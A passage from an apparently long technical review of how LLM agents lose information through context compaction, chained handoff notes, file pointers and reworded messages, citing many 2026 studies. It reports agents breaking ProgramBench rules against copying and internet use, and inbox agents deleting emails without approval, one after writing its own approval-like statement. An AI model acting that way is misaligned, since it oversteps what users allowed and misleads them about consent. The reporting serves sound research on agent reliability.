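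Salle and colleagues provide the best evidence on flagship models of early 2026. They used ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. Its task prompt has three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to check which of these rules each summary still included.

| Model | Average number of rules missing | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
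|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. A person who labelled 110 of the summaries largely agreed with the judge. In most of the disagreements, the judge counted a rule as kept but the person counted it as missing, so the true losses may be slightly higher than measured.

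The gap between the models is partly due to how often they compacted. The first summary in a run was missing 0.92 rules on average, and summaries written from earlier summaries were missing more. At the lowest trigger setting, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the study's benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so more of Codex's summaries came late in a run.

These losses don't explain why some agents cheated, because the agents that broke the rules began doing so before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could even cause the losses, since an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it.

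### Keeping the constraints in a separate list

Asking the summariser to preserve every lasting instruction helps, but not enough. When Wang and colleagues added this request to Anthropic's prompt, retention on chat histories rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The paper's better solution stores the constraints separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives, along with the assistant's previous message and the list of constraints found so far. If the user has given a new lasting instruction, the model adds it to the list. At compaction, the program appends the list to the summary. The table gives averages over the compactors.

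| Histories | Retention in summary | Retention in list | Compliance without list | Compliance with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The small model's task is easier than the summariser's because it involves looking for instructions in one message at a time. The list also comes after the summary, close to the next request, where models follow constraints best. Chen got a similar result by reinserting the original rule after every compaction, which brought violations back to zero and took about 47 tokens.

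The list covers only what users write, so it would miss a rule that appears in a policy document or a tool's output. The procedure, as Wang and colleagues describe it, also has no step for removing a constraint that the user withdraws; it only adds them.

An agent can also break a constraint that it can see. In the inbox experiment, agents still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions where the instruction was restated. In one, the agent wrote a statement that resembled approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight emails. Chen's result of zero comes from an easier test, in which the agent made a single tool call directly after reading the rule, whereas the inbox sessions could run for hundreds of turns. Text in the context influences what a model does but can't prevent an action.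 For irreversible actions, developers can build the tool so that it won't run until the user approves.

### Costs that completion rates don't show

Little of this shows up in standard benchmarks. In Salle and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that compaction mostly maintained or improved the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points and fell only once, by 1.2 points for Claude at the tightest limit. Such benchmarks usually have a fixed goal and keep the agent's work on disk, so the agent can reread most of what a summary omits.

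Rereading files takes extra steps. *CliffCompaction* (2026) counted rereads by Kimi K2.7 on programming tasks and found about 11 per task without compaction. Summarising added 2.35 rereads per task, and methods that discard old tool outputs added 3.8 to 5.

The increase can be much larger. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), Shuyu Liu (not the Liu who ran the handoff experiments) gave agents ten planning tasks to finish within 24 turns. When a program cut the history to a fifth by deleting old turns, GPT-5.5 made 63.9 calls to look up information instead of 21.0. It completed 85 percent of the tasks, compared with 80 percent before, a difference well within chance, so anyone measuring only the completion rate would have missed that the calls had tripled.

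That result concerns deletion, and a good summary may avoid most of the extra lookups. With a DeepSeek model, the agent needed 19.0 lookups with the full history, 55.1 with deletion, and 19.5 with a summary of the same length that kept the observed facts. In a second environment, where the agent could observe the relevant facts directly, Shuyu Liu found no surge even with deletion.

A summary can also make a later instruction impossible to carry out. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) tested what happens when a user corrects an earlier mistake. Suppose an order contains 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, and the agent has wrongly put the pens at $27 and the total at $55. When the user points out the mistake about the pens, the agent can calculate the right total, $46, if its notes keep the prices and quantities, but not if they keep only the $55.

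Four of the eight models tested did worse with such a note than with an empty one, because they confidently repeated the wrong total but declined to answer when the note was empty. The other four mostly declined in both cases, but when they had to fill in a required answer field, they entered the old total 72 to 100 percent of the time.

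## Summaries written from earlier summaries

An agent on a long task may have to compact its history several times. At the second compaction, the early history is no longer in the context window, so the model writes the new summary from the old one and whatever has happened since. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) describes each summary as both the agent's only account of the history it replaced and the material for the next summary. A chain of agents that leave notes for one another works the same way.

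Let hₖ be the record of the k-th stretch of work, nₖ the note that follows it, and w the step of writing a note. A writer that compresses the record once produces

nₖ = w(h₁, h₂, …, hₖ)

and a writer that compresses the previous note again produces

nₖ = w(nₖ₋₁, hₖ)

The two notes can be equally long, but in the second case a detail from h₁ reaches nₖ only if every writer up to that point kept it.

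Suppose pump B stops only when the temperature is below 5 °C and the tank is less than half full. On Monday it stops at 3 °C with the tank at 40 percent. On Tuesday it runs at 2 °C with the tank at 80 percent, and on Wednesday it runs at 12 °C with the tank at 40 percent. Anyone with all three logs can see that neither cold nor a low tank is enough alone. But Monday's agent has no evidence that the tank matters, so it writes "Pump B stopped at 3 °C". Tuesday's agent reads that note, sees the pump run in the cold, and can't tell what was different on Monday. Later agents can't work out the rule from these notes, even though each note is accurate.

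### Games whose rules fit in 300 characters

Liu used 56 small text games, called worlds, to measure how much repeated compression hurts an agent's performance. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how the dials must be set. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has first made one other move. If the agent takes too long, everything stops. The agent isn't told these rules or the goal. Its only guide to the goal is a row of five marks that light up as it makes progress, and its score is the highest mark it reaches.

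Each attempt at a world is called a life and lasts at most 13 to 60 moves, depending on the world. Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and consecutive lives use different versions. Notes that state rules therefore stay useful to the next player, but lists of winning moves don't. The objects have invented names, so a model can't recall the answer from its training.

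Every world also has a designer's note that states all the rules in 300 characters or fewer. DeepSeek's deepseek-v4.1-flash reached the goal in 95.8 percent of lives with the note and 0.6 percent without it, so the limit is tight but sufficient.

The 56 sets of rules contain 323 facts, and each fact has a multiple-choice question that includes the option "the note does not say". This tests fact recall in a harder setting, because the writers first have to discover the facts. Two grading models agreed on 91.1 percent of 1,591 answers.

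Liu then compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row. The letters stand for the average score in lives 5 to 8.

| Score | Who plays | What the player of a new life has | What the writer of a note can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Eight agents in a chain | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life |
| C | Eight agents in a chain | A 300-character note | The full record of all lives so far |
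| F | Eight agents in a chain | The full record of all earlier lives | No note |
| M | One agent | Its whole conversation | No note |

The handoff loss is M − R, the advantage of an agent that keeps its history over a chain that passes on notes. Each row of the table differs from the next in one respect, so the loss splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F is the cost of changing the agent, F − C the cost of compressing the record once, and C − R the cost of compressing repeatedly. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol had R = 1.65, C = 3.47, F = 4.29 and M = 4.24 on the ten worlds where its loss was largest, which gives

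2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent cost nothing measurable, and repeated compression accounted for 1.82 of the 2.59 marks, or 70 percent.

### Every model learned less in a chain

All six models had a handoff loss, and none of the 95 percent confidence intervals included zero. The table covers all 56 worlds for every model except deepseek-v4.1-flash, which played 31. The last column shows how many lives a single agent needed to match the score of the chain's eighth agent.

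| Model | No information | Chain with notes (R) | One agent (M) | Designer's note | Loss | Equivalent lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 | 4.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 | 2.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
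| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 | 3.0 |

Chains of eight agents reached the same score as a single agent after about 2.5 to 4 lives. The chains still learned, and their scores rose until the last life.

The loss depends on how much the single agent learned. A single gpt-6-luna agent learned little in eight lives, so its chain could not fall far behind. As a share of the single agent's gain over an uninformed agent, the loss was 19 percent for gpt-6-astra, 26 percent for gpt-6.1-sol and 30 to 48 percent for the other four models.

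With a more capable model, the loss occurs in harder worlds. The single gpt-6.1-sol agent solved 13 worlds within two lives, and chains of the same model lost only 0.03 marks there. The chains lost 0.62 marks on the 20 worlds that the single agent solved in its third or fourth life, and 1.01 on the 23 that it solved later or never. The weaker models lost most in other worlds, which were easy for the two strongest models.

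### How much comes from repeated compression

Liu ran all four conditions on three models, each on the ten worlds where its own loss was largest.

| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Total loss | Share from repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 82% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 | 70% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 | 40% |

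The 82 percent for gpt-6-astra is partly due to the negative number in its first column. Its fresh agents did better with the full record than the single agent did with its own conversation, which reduces the total used to calculate the share. If the loss is measured from the record condition instead (F − R), repeated compression accounts for 60 percent of it for gpt-6-astra, 69 percent for gpt-6.1-sol and 47 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. The weaker model gained less from the record because it was also worse at summarising it.

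Choosing the ten worst worlds also exaggerates the effect. Some worlds made the list because their chains were unlucky, and a new run would do better there even if the method stayed the same. On all 56 worlds, writing each note from the record raised gpt-6.1-sol from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 61 percent of its loss. On the 29 worlds that Liu ran for gpt-6-astra, the same change recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost. The two strongest models therefore still improve in these wider tests, although the average gain per world is much smaller than on the selected ten.

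### Missing rules and forgotten ones

Liu's explanation is the same as in the pump example. An agent writes down what it has concluded. If a rule takes several lives to work out, the early agents have only puzzling observations, which they leave out because they don't know the observations matter. Later agents can't compare those observations with their own. The theory of iterated learning also suggests that a chain will lose evidence in this way.

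The graded notes mostly fit this pattern. With gpt-6.1-sol, notes in the ordinary chain stated 30 percent of the facts correctly after the first life and 50 percent after the fifth, then stopped improving. On the 12 worlds graded for both kinds of chain, late notes contained 47 percent of the facts when the writer had the record and 24 percent when it didn't. Late notes misstated only 6 percent of the facts.

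But the chains also forgot rules that they had already found. A fact that was right in one note was right in the next in 89 percent of cases, so each hop lost 11 percent of the correct facts. A missing fact appeared in the next note in 14 percent of cases. If these rates were constant and wrong facts counted as missing, the share p of correct facts would settle where losses equal gains:

0.11p = 0.14(1 − p), so p = 0.56

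Starting from 30 percent, this simple model predicts 48 percent after the fifth life, close to the measured 50. With no forgetting and the same rate of additions, the eighth note would contain about 76 percent. That figure is too optimistic, because the facts still missing late in a chain are probably the difficult ones, and some of the apparent forgetting may be inconsistent grading. Still, Liu's title, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, describes only part of the loss. C − R includes both rules that no earlier agent saw and rules that an earlier note dropped, because a writer with the full record can find either kind.

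### Instructions that failed and longer notes

Telling the writer to produce a better note did little. The table shows the average score of gpt-6.1-sol on its ten worst worlds. With the record available and the same 300 characters, the score was 3.47.

| What the writer had to do | Limit in characters | Score | Score with the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one | 300 | 1.98 | 1.65 |
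| Keep a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 300 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Keep the same ledger | 600 | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark what it has verified and record what it can't explain | 1,500 | 3.49 | 3.83 |

Liu's explanation suggests using the last instruction, which asks for the observations that writers tend to omit. The paper gives a result for it only at 1,500 characters, where the plain request already did well, so it is unclear whether it would help in a short note.

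With the plain request, longer notes raised the score from 1.65 at 300 characters to 3.83 at 1,500, with no further gain at 3,000. Liu attributes the gain to writers having room to pass on their observations along with their conclusions. When the writer already had the record, raising the limit to 1,500 characters made no difference.

For gpt-6.1-sol, the longer note written from an earlier note (3.83) did better than the short note written from the record (3.47), while for the other two models the short note from the record did slightly better. Where there is room for an extra thousand characters, lengthening the note is the easier remedy. It may not work as well on real tasks, because a life in these worlds has a few dozen moves and most of what happened fits in a paragraph.

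Liu recommends keeping the record outside the working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary, which "costs storage, not context". This saves context for the agent that continues the work, but the summary writer still has to read the record. An agent compacts its history when it gets too long, so after several compactions the full record may not fit in the writer's context window. Even when it fits, reading it takes many tokens. The writer could search the record for what the new summary needs, but Liu didn't test this.

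The worlds are synthetic and small, and Liu does not claim that the loss would be as large in software engineering or other real work. Worlds were kept only if a model failed without the rules and succeeded with them, which favours tasks where notes matter. Five of the six models come from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek. The code isn't public, so nobody else can yet rerun the games or check the facts and questions.

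### Sudden collapse and invented tasks

A model that repeatedly rewrites a text can also lose most of it in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes one such case on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. A model rewrote its accumulated advice in full after every step. At step 60 the text had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite left 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent had reached without any advice. This is a single case. A program could easily catch this kind of loss by comparing the length of each version with the last.

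The information that summaries add follows a different pattern from the information they omit. Min and Chen analysed 667 summaries that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with OpenClaw's summarising prompt while working on AppWorld tasks. They called an entry unsupported if neither the apps' outputs nor the previous summary established it. Of the entries for exact identifiers, 3.4 percent were unsupported, compared with 67.7 percent of the open to-do items.

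Such unsupported entries did not accumulate from one summary to the next. Among decisions and to-do items, only 20.5 percent of them reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3 percent three summaries later. The number per summary stayed at about four because the model wrote new ones each time. OpenClaw's prompt asks for decisions and next steps, so each compaction gives the model another chance to reinterpret the task.

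In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary described this as sending the list of movies, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific summary entry, and 25 of these 29 entries were unsupported or contradicted by an output.

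The analysis did not count the user's original request as a source, because the agent can still see it after compaction, so an accurate restatement of the request could count as unsupported. The analysis also covers only failed runs. Agents presumably follow their summaries in successful runs too, so the figure of 29 of 35 doesn't show how often following an entry leads to failure.

Min and Chen address this with a filter that deletes unsupported entries after every compaction. With the filter, the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across two benchmarks and two models. In long chains, however, an invented entry that gets past the filter once will count as supported from then on, because the filter accepts the previous summary as a source. Checking entries against the stored record would prevent this.

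### Human players who left messages

Liu's design follows an experiment with people, reported in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021). Eighty people formed ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, then left a message for the next player. A separate group played alone with unlimited lives.

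In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average individual, after roughly the same number of lives. The messages grew from a median of two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. In some chains, a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had completed, but the chain often recovered immediately because the good advice was still in the message.

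People have not yet been tested in Liu's worlds, and the experiments differ in several ways that may explain people's apparent advantage over models. In the human experiment, the text box already contained the previous message, so a player who did nothing passed it on intact, whereas Liu's agents normally wrote a new note. The human messages could also grow, and every generation played the same levels from the start, so a description of a route remained useful. Tessler and colleagues caution that messages written from scratch might not have produced the same accumulation.

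Asking gpt-6.1-sol to revise the inherited note raised its score only from 1.65 to 1.98, so editable text alone doesn't explain the difference. But that test kept the 300-character limit, which forces a writer to delete text whenever it adds any. Counted by character, about 80 percent of the human players' edits were additions.

### Taking over unfinished code

Coding tasks are a more realistic test of a handoff, and the files preserve much of the work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at up to three points in each of 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports with tests. They froze the code at each of the 181 interruptions and had a new agent take over with one of four kinds of information. The first agent was always Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows the share of tasks solved and, in brackets, the median number of events,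 meaning actions and tool outputs.

| What the successor received besides the task | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code only | 46.4% (99) | 42.5% (49) | 34.3% (175) |
| The code and the full log | 52.5% (41) | 49.2% (21) | 49.2% (73) |
| The code and free-form notes | 51.4% (53) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (123) |
| The code and notes with fixed fields | 50.8% (55) | 43.6% (39) | 44.8% (125) |

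Any account of the earlier work saved effort, because successors with only the code had to rediscover what their predecessor had changed, tested and seen fail. The effect on how many tasks were solved was smaller. The full log helped all three models significantly, while the notes did so only for Devstral.

In Liu's terms, the log corresponds to F, and the notes correspond to C because a model wrote them directly from the log. Compressing the log once into notes reduced the share of tasks solved by about 1 to 6 percentage points. Nothing in the study corresponds to R, because no agent wrote notes from other notes. The study therefore can't show whether coding notes deteriorate over a series of takeovers.

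The first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters with the full log, compared with about 10,000 with notes. But the log didn't always increase the total number of prompt tokens. Devstral explored less when it had the log, so it used 1.66 million prompt tokens per takeover, compared with 2.30 million with either kind of note. These totals exclude the tokens used to write the notes.

In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent had already fixed the bug, and the successor only had to avoid breaking the fix. The 110 unfinished cases where no earlier feature was broken are a better test of handing over work. Successors given only the code solved 14 to 24 percent of these, and those also given the best kind of information solved 24 to 28 percent. Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without them. KC and Budathoki found notes that described what had happened correctly but omitted the exact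 test command or a warning, and successors that trusted a wrong interpretation instead of checking the code.

### Passing files instead of retelling them

A system can avoid some retelling by storing a text once and passing on its location. Anthropic's 2025 account of its research product recommends this to limit the "game of telephone". A sub-agent saves its report, code or chart in an external store and sends the lead agent only a short reference. The result can then bypass the lead agent, which also saves the tokens needed to copy it. The advice appears in an appendix of tips, without measurements.

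*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a strict version for mathematical research. One agent breaks a problem into smaller statements and saves them in a file. The coordinating agent doesn't read the file and gives the next agent, such as a verifier, only the part it needs. The paper calls the sequence of files losslessly preserved, which is true of the copying, but each agent still writes a new file from the one it received and can lose content in doing so, as in any other relay.

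Pointers can also supplement a summary. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, gives an agent a reference to the full history file after summarising, so it can search for missing details. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps a log of each session outside the context window, and the agent can request parts of it. Both methods preserve information that repeated summarising would discard, but this helps only if the agent looks for it.

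*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a pointer to a file include the file's size, location and fingerprint (a code that changes if the content does), and whether the content is complete. It found only two practitioners' accounts in favour of storing tool output in files, and no strong studies.

A later experiment shows how the method can fail. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), Zhang, Chundur and colleagues had agents run a chemistry simulator and answer 158 multiple-choice questions about its output. The agents received the simulator's report either directly in their context or as a file with a table of contents. With the file, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, although the second drop was not statistically significant. Accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.4 and two Claude models. When GPT-5.2 continued from identical simulations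 under both conditions, its accuracy was 9.4 points lower with the file, and the confidence interval excluded zero.

The three GPT models did not open the report in 42 to 60 percent of runs. Instead, they read a smaller file they had the simulator produce, which gave the same values with more digits. In one case the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent truncated this to 2.750 instead of rounding it, and so chose the wrong answer. Many of the questions had options that differed only in the last digit, so this mistake would matter less in most other work.

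Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help. Telling them to answer from the report almost eliminated the skipping, and GPT-5.2 scored 66.8 percent, close to the 67.7 percent it scored with the report in its context. GPT-5.1 recovered only part of its loss. A pointer should therefore also identify the authoritative file. The log should show whether the receiver opened it, because Zhang and colleagues could not have found the cause from the final answers alone.

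## How the receiver uses a message, and whether rewording changes the result

In the chemistry experiment, the correct values were available in a file, and some agents still chose the wrong answer. Even with the right information in front of it, a receiver can fail in three ways:

- It misreads a complete message, as Qwen3.5-27B did when it had all 1,024 entries of a table and got 3 of 25 lookups wrong. To find such errors, a tester gives the receiver messages that are known to be complete.
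- It changes its answer when only the wording of the message changes. To find this, a tester compares its answers to several wordings.
- It trusts a wrong message over correct evidence of its own. To find this, a tester compares its answers with and without the message.

### The rewording test

A receiver is robust to rewording if its answer stays the same when the message changes in wording but not in meaning. The test has five steps:

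1. Collect messages and give each one a question with a short, fixed set of answers.
2. Write several new versions of each message and discard those that change the meaning.
3. Give the original and one new version to separate fresh sessions of the receiver, and record whether the answers differ. Do the same for the other versions.
4. Give the original to another fresh session without changing a word, and record whether the answer differs from the first.
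5. Subtract the rate of change in step 4 from the average rate in step 3.

Suppose a scheduling agent reads 200 maintenance messages and decides for each whether to restart the pump, wait or order a part. When it reads reworded versions of the messages, 36 decisions (18 percent) change. When it reads the identical messages again, 14 decisions (7 percent) change. Rewording therefore accounts for about 11 percentage points of the change. With only 200 messages, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 5 to 17 points.

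Rerunning the unchanged message is necessary because most models choose words partly at random, and the output of hosted models can vary even at temperature 0. The tester also has to compare the rate of changed answers per rewording with the rate per repeat. If a receiver changes its answer in 7 percent of repeats, five independent repeats would produce at least one change in 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30 percent, of cases. A tester who counts messages with any change among five rewordings could mistake this random variation for an effect of wording.

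The service may also vary over the day. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) describes a one-day baseline of 6,000 runs, with 50 prompts repeated 30 times on each of four model configurations. The configurations alternated so that a temporary problem at a provider wouldn't affect only one of them.

### When subtracting the noise misleads

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applied this method to 25 models acting as judges, a role similar to a grader's in a fidelity test. Each judge received an item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded version. The table shows how often two verdicts agreed when the judge decided whether a statement was factually correct or rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

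| Judge | Factuality, same wording | Factuality, reworded | Coherence, same wording | Coherence, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 91.6% | 73.6% |
| deepseek-v4-flash-ds | 90.0% | 88.8% | 63.0% | 62.8% |

In the last row, the judge's coherence verdict changes in more than a third of cases even when the input is repeated unchanged. This leaves little agreement for rewording to reduce, so the drop of only 0.2 points doesn't show that the judge is more robust than Claude Opus 4.7. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference when agreement on the repeat is below 90 percent. A tester should report agreement on the repeat and agreement after rewording, along with the difference.

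Among the judges above that limit, rewording caused average losses of 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on factuality, 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant of two passages. Judges from the same company tend to share weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the first two losses were clearly larger than the 2-point threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful effect. Ratings on a scale were thus much less stable than choices between two options.

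These tests reworded the instruction but not the content, whereas a relay rewords the content. They are therefore good evidence of how stable graders are, but only indirect evidence of how a receiver responds to a reworded message.

### Why stable answers don't prove fidelity

By design, the stability score from Bellibatlu and colleagues is perfect for a judge that gives the same wrong verdict under both wordings. Similarly, in a relay, if the pump message wrongly gives "a bad seal" as the cause, every faithful rewording will too, and a perfectly stable receiver will order a new seal each time. Because the rewordings come from the message, they can't reveal an error that was already in it, so finding one requires comparing the message with the source.

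An ambiguous message can also cause unstable answers. For example, "fails in the cold" leaves unclear how often the pump fails. Messages with one clear answer are better suited to the test.

### Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

The result depends on the rewordings keeping the same meaning, and models don't reliably preserve it. In the experiments by Belem and colleagues, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 24 to 64 percent of sentences, depending on the model and the kind of text. If a paraphrase drops a "may", the receiver should react to the change in meaning.

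*AlienBench* (2026) prompts models to imagine a creature on an alien planet and scores how unusual the result is. One of its five alternative prompts adds that the creature "evolved" there, a small change that gives the model a hint as well as rewording the prompt. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and 5.27 to 7.97 with the alternatives, but because of such hints, the whole difference can't be attributed to wording.

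*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used three filters on questions that GPT-4.1-mini had reworded. The first discarded versions that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original, because they had barely changed. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini checked whether both versions asked for exactly the same information. In the third, a separate entailment model checked that each version entailed the other, so that GPT-4.1-mini was not the only model checking its own rewordings. People then judged about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that the meaning was the same in 92 to 98 percent of them.

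*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a stricter check. Two model judges each had to confirm that a rewording had the same meaning, preserved the task's constraints, was natural English and differed substantially in wording. The researchers discarded any rewording that either judge rejected, without trying to repair it. They read 50 of the accepted rewordings and found no change of meaning. For relays, a tester should also have the judges check that certainty and scope are unchanged, since a general question about meaning can miss changes in either.

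### How much wording matters to current models

Average accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and graded each answer correct, incorrect or (for factual questions only) not attempted. For each question, they compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all wordings.

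| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result | Questions with a different result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 94.2% | 92.4% | 4.1% |

For GPT-4o, the gains and losses cancelled out exactly, so a developer who compared only the averages before and after changing the message format would have concluded that the change had no effect. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more stable on average, but both groups were still affected.

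The team relied on deterministic settings rather than a repeat run to rule out random variation, so some of the changes may be noise. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tests models that score a robot's progress from images, measured both noise and the effect of rewording. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 over repeated calls and 0.52 over rewordings of the robot's instruction, so noise was a minor part of the variation there.

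Hua and colleagues, whose work Bellibatlu and colleagues discuss, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from rigid scoring, which marks correct answers wrong because of their form. Fixed answer options, such as "restart" and "wait", avoid most of this problem.

Faghih and colleagues also had models reword a question themselves before answering it. On SimpleQA, six of seven models then gave more correct answers, which they present as an improvement. But in five of those six, wrong answers increased by more because the models declined fewer questions, so a receiver that treats guesses as facts would be worse off. GPT-3.5's correct answers, for example, rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, and its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent.

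### Rewording as a baseline for other changes

A rewording test also helps interpret tests that remove information. Suppose a tester deletes the word "may" from 100 messages and the receiver changes 15 decisions. If edits of the same size that keep the meaning change 14 decisions, the test provides almost no evidence about the effect of losing the hedge.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found this pattern in medicine. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of 919 exam cases when they changed the patient's gender, and in 14.1 percent when they paraphrased one sentence instead. They then re-examined an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical decisions, comparing its edits with paraphrases that altered about as many tokens. Only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant.

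Counting changed answers can also miss real effects. If the receiver's probability of "restart" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its decision stays the same. Where the model's probabilities are available, Yang and colleagues recommend measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ R) + ½ D(Q ‖ R)

P and Q are the receiver's probabilities before and after the edit, R is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced in the section on chains. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, the result is about 0.014 nats, while the count of changed answers does not increase.

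### When a wrong message overrides the receiver's evidence

An ideal receiver could ignore a bad message, so receiving one would never make it less accurate. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested whether real models can do this. They define the value of a message as

τ = accuracy with the message − accuracy without it

A negative τ means that the receiver would have done better alone.

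The 750 test items came from five benchmarks: BIRD, which involves writing database queries; HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several passages; and DROP, which tests reading comprehension. GPT-4o-mini wrote a message with its reasoning and a draft answer, which was wrong in 13 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. One of five receivers then got the question, the evidence needed to answer it, and either the message or a neutral placeholder.

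Gong and colleagues counted an item as solvable for a receiver if the receiver answered it correctly without the message in at least two of three runs. In 297 of 2,667 such cases (11.1 percent), the receiver answered incorrectly when given the message. The table gives the rates on four benchmarks. On DROP, this happened in 23 of 483 cases across all receivers, about 5 percent.

| Receiver | BIRD | LBMusique | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
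|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.7% | 11.7% | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.7% | 14.5% | 10.5% | 4.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 32.0% | 22.0% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 16.7% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 32%" comes from the highest of 25 combinations, in which 24 of Kimi-K2.6's 75 answers were overridden. The abstract attributes this to incorrect messages, but the message was right for some of the 75 items. In the combinations the team could check, about 90 percent of the overridden answers did follow a wrong message.

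On the four benchmarks in the table, messages changed 274 correct answers to wrong ones, but they also changed 202 wrong answers to correct ones. Across all five benchmarks, the average τ was −0.6 points, with a confidence interval from −4.1 to 3.3. As with rewording, the average was near zero even though many answers changed in both directions.

The receivers mostly adopted the sender's particular mistake. The team audited 82 overridden answers, and in 77 of them (94 percent) the receiver's new answer matched the wrong answer in the message. All 82 came from HotpotQA and LBMusique, so the figure doesn't cover BIRD, where overriding was most common.

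To find out whether the conclusion itself caused the change, the team had another model rewrite each message to support the opposite conclusion. The receiver's evidence stayed the same. These are the scores on HotpotQA:

| Sender's original answer | No message | Original message | Reversed conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
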